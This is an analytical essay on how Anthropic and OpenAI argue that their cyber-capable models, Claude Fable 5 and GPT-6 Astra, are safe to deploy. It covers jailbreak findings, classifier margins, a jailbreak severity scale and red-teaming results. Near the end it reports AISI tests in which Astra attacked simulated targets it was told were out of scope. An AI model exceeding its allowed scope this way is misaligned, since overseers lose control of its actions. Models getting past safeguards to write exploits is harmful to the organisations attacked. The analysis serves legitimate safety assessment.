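People who defend computer systems often ask a model for the same things as people who attack them. For example, a company may hire specialists to break into its network so that it can fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Like a criminal, the specialists have to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder could use) and write exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Anthropic notes that the two cases differ only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't check either by reading the conversation.

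Cyber harm can also follow much faster than biological harm. The attacker needs no laboratory or materials, and a model with the right tools can carry out much of the attack itself. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, running without its cyber safeguards, typically took about 15 hours to compromise a simulated company network in tests that the UK's AISI published in December 2026. In its 2025 argument about biological weapons, Anthropic allowed for a public universal jailbreak on one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needs 15 hours could wait for such a day and complete the attack within it.

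There are probably also far more attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Some attackers may have had several accounts, others will have escaped notice, and many presumably wanted money rather than a catastrophe, so the figure can't be used as the number of attempts in a risk calculation. Anthropic also concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by their "orchestration", roughly how well they coordinate models and tools, rather than by their technical skill. This makes it harder to build a cyber safety case around a novice who lacks knowledge.

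### Anthropic's case for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less guarded version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Clymer and colleagues use a similar comparison with a weaker model. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down the ones that succeeded. It did not claim that nobody could get past the safeguards.

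Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, which it published in July.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
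| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The line between high and low risk depends partly on what other models can do. This is a sensible way to decide what is worth withholding, but it is hard to apply to individual requests. Someone who asks a model to check a program for flaws may not know whether it contains a flaw that is easy to find or one that only Mythos 5 could find, and a classifier can't determine this from the request.

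Anthropic responds with the same kind of safety margin it used for biology. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful), and a request for a working exploit scores 80. If someone disguises the request so that it scores 50, blocking everything above 60 would let it through, but blocking everything above 30 would stop it. The lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 30 and 60. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

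The company said at launch that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no blocked request, but that share varies widely between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or a weaker model answered them. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened with every task. A wide margin therefore inconveniences programmers and makes it harder for outsiders to measure what the model can do.

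As with biology, the requests that the classifiers block go to a weaker model, here Claude Opus 4.8. This lets Anthropic set a wider margin, because a user whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The argument again depends on the weaker model adding an acceptable amount of risk, which Anthropic has largely assumed by comparing Fable 5 with models already on the market.

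Anthropic also requires business customers to let it keep their conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days, a change it says has real drawbacks. The records help it study jailbreaks and spot attacks spread over many requests. They do little against an attack that is over in a day, because Anthropic may not read the evidence until the damage is done. The safety case should credit the records with helping Anthropic repair the safeguards, and perhaps with deterring some attacks.

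Vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, can also get the blocked help through Mythos 5. Their accounts need a separate argument, as do other forms of trusted access.

Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and by 12 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic's statement doesn't give the hours for each tester, and some testers were more productive than others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools.

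Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and AISI's may have unblocked too few. But AISI's specialists were making progress within days, so the lack of a universal jailbreak may be partly due to how long they had to look. Fable 5 still looked harder to break than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours in April.

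### The June suspension

Soon after the launch, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS says officials heard similar reports about researchers at several other companies. It also says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

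On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

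Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It trained the classifier described earlier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The less guarded model came back first, presumably because the government could control who had access to it.

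The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had found the model too restrictive even before the new classifier. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, testers in the department that issued the directive thought well even of the safeguards in place when it was issued.

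### What the two sides disagreed about

Nobody seems to have disputed that the technique worked. The disagreement was about how much an attacker could gain from it.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it revealed nothing special about Fable 5. On 12 June, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

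The government's position is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the concern. According to CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS still considered the severity contested on 26 June. There is a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear. Anthropic says that, without safeguards, the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. If the jailbreak had given attackers access to those skills, they could have done serious damage before the tests were finished.

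In safety-case terms, the main claim was that the guarded model adds no more risk than models people could already use. The safeguards were running as intended, and Anthropic had never claimed they would stop every narrow jailbreak. The dispute was over whether this jailbreak was narrow and harmless enough that the main claim still held.

Anthropic's comparison supports its position, but only for the vulnerabilities in the report. If the researchers had tried the technique only on code with easy flaws, weaker models would have found the same flaws and the comparison would have looked just as reassuring, even if the technique also worked on much harder code. To show the technique's limits, Anthropic would have had to try it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find and report how many it uncovered. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but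 its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

The exploit demonstration is also hard to place in Anthropic's categories. In June, Anthropic described the finding as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Its July list classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. The two descriptions are consistent if one judges the exploit by how little it added to what weaker models could do. But someone who judged it by its category could fairly say that the safeguards failed to stop something they were meant to block.

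The sides may also have disagreed about how quickly a developer has to respond. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer has a month to correct a failure, whereas the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release. A grace period in a safety case is of little practical use if the government isn't willing to wait that long.

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard that the directive implied, arguing that all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling every model that has one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. CNAS also wants a standing process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies'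 models and rate its severity. Anthropic made the same comparison itself, but the agencies have no commercial stake in the result.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft has four criteria. CNAS had proposed four of its own a few days earlier, and three of them are similar to Anthropic's.

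| Anthropic's criterion | What raises the score | Closest criterion from CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | None |
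| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of the technique more easily | Diffusion |
| None | | Depth: whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or long autonomous tasks |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can't lower the resulting level but can raise it, for example if a single finding, such as a critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous on its own.

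Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Jailbreaking a model to find it at that time would have given a large capability gain, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The gain today would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. A zero on this criterion ends the assessment, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is.

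IT Brief New Zealand notes that this shifting baseline matters when judging whether a jailbreak creates a new risk. A drawback of any baseline tied to the market is that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever another company releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Adding the scores is also questionable. Suppose every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret jailbreak that helps experts with many kinds of attack, but takes months of specialist work to find and use, might score 4, 4, 0 and 0. A well-known jailbreak that helps slightly with one vulnerability might score 1, 0, 3 and 4. Both total 8 and start at the same level, although a well-funded group that obtained the secret jailbreak could do far more damage with it. The assessor could raise the secret jailbreak's level, but the scale would then depend on the assessor's judgement in the cases where a common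 standard would help most.

The scale would not have settled the June dispute either. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing new, so it would score zero for capability gain and count as CJS-0. An official who thought the technique could reach further would score it differently. The rule against lowering a level doesn't stop a developer from choosing a low score for capability gain in the first place. Companies and governments would also have to agree on which models to use for comparison, who runs the tests and how quickly the developer must respond at each level for the scale to work between them.

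Anthropic's page still describes the scale as an early draft. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system.

### OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level either by meeting the test described earlier, on finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

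The main evidence comes from exercises in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to find unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combine them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

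Astra's results in outside tests were slightly less dramatic. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI still applied the Critical label, although a company that wanted to avoid it might have cited these results.

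OpenAI considers two ways Astra could lead to severe harm. A malicious user could get Astra's help with an attack, or the model could take harmful action that nobody asked for. A misuse safety case covers only the first. OpenAI's scenarios for malicious use are a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also considers users who split an attack into individually allowed steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

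The public version of Astra has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Classifiers check the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while another system examines it. A two-stage monitor like the one for ChatGPT agent blocks high-risk answers, which for ordinary users include help with large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and with combining exploits. OpenAI can also ban accounts or switch suspicious ones to stricter refusals, which rule out most dual-use help.

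OpenAI's best-known result is that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI switched off the other safeguards for this test, so it measures only the models' refusals. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts specifically to beat its older models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on.

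Even 91.5% wouldn't be enough without the other layers. If an attacker tried ten prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time.

OpenAI also tested the complete system. Previously reported jailbreaks and variations on them produced no successful exploits on its benchmark. Its automated search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI says it has put measures in place against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The testers could see Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which real attackers can't.

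Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards, knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI says they found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough for that help to be useful. The testers may therefore have found weaker jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they worked. It gives a figure for the computing time spent on automated attacks, but that doesn't show how many different ideas those attacks tried or how good the ideas were.

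Defenders who need more help can apply for Daybreak Blue, a level of access for people and organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Individual members must turn on stronger account security. OpenAI first opened the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue.

| Kind of task | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
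|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These figures show how much the standard safeguards withhold and how much an attacker could gain by stealing a vetted user's account. Some limits remain with Daybreak Blue. On a separate set of unrestricted cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

OpenAI sets out the argument in more detail in an unpublished internal report. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public version gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

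### The two arguments compared

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk is comparable to that of models already in use | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Blocked requests | A weaker model answers | The system withholds the answer |
| Strictness | A wide margin for general users | Stricter for accounts that look risky |
| Vetted users | Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards | Daybreak Blue, with some limits still in place |
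| Human testing | Thousands of hours, no universal jailbreak | Four outside organisations, no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Anthropic's claim is easier to check, because testers can give a jailbroken Fable 5 and its competitors the same tasks. But it becomes easier to satisfy as competitors improve. Once Astra was widely available, "existing models" included one that OpenAI rates as Critical. Fable 5 could then let through more dangerous help than in June and still look comparable to existing models. OpenAI's claim doesn't depend on what others release, but OpenAI doesn't state a level of risk, so outsiders can't tell what would count as failing to meet the claim.

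The companies also differ in which users their false alarms affect. Anthropic's wide margin applies from a user's first request, so it works against an attacker with a new account, but it burdens every programmer whose work looks suspicious. OpenAI reserves its strictest refusals for accounts that have given it reason for concern, which should bother fewer legitimate users. As with biology, this gives less protection against someone who opens a new account and already has a working jailbreak. That is a significant weakness against cyber misuse, where an attack may need only one day of access.

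OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted, and Anthropic has said much the same about Fable 5. Both expect to relax their safeguards as they get better at identifying defenders. Each change would need new evidence that attackers can't exploit it. The same applies to the narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced for Fable 5 in August.

### What outside testers have found since

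In the July search described earlier, FAR.AI found no cheap universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For Astra, the most detailed public results from outside testers come from tests of the model without its cyber safeguards.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) describes a test of whether Astra would attack targets outside the security exercise it was given. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI clarified which systems were in scope. All the targets were simulated, and AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed this.

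Nobody had asked Astra to attack those targets, so the result falls under OpenAI's second route to harm and is not evidence about malicious users. OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.6 Sol going after forbidden targets in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Because the two sets of tests disagree, neither is a reliable guide to how Astra behaves in other settings.

The result still matters indirectly for the misuse argument because, as AISI notes, OpenAI's standard safeguards are also meant to block this behaviour. A jailbreak that disabled the cyber classifiers could therefore weaken protection against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. A safety case that treated these as separate risks with separate defences would understate the total risk.

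In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that experts had reviewed for security and that had no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Given 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is very likely at least 78%. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

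A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models started with access to some internal systems, though without login details, so the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. Real attackers would also have to avoid security staff watching for them.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the models as the public uses them. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI similarly said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access.

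That reply is correct, but it relies more heavily on the safeguards, and safeguards that were adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be adequate for a model that is so much better at attacking networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. AISI could test OpenAI's argument more directly by repeating Zero Energy with the safeguards on, giving skilled testers a fixed time to get past them, and reporting how many runs still succeed.
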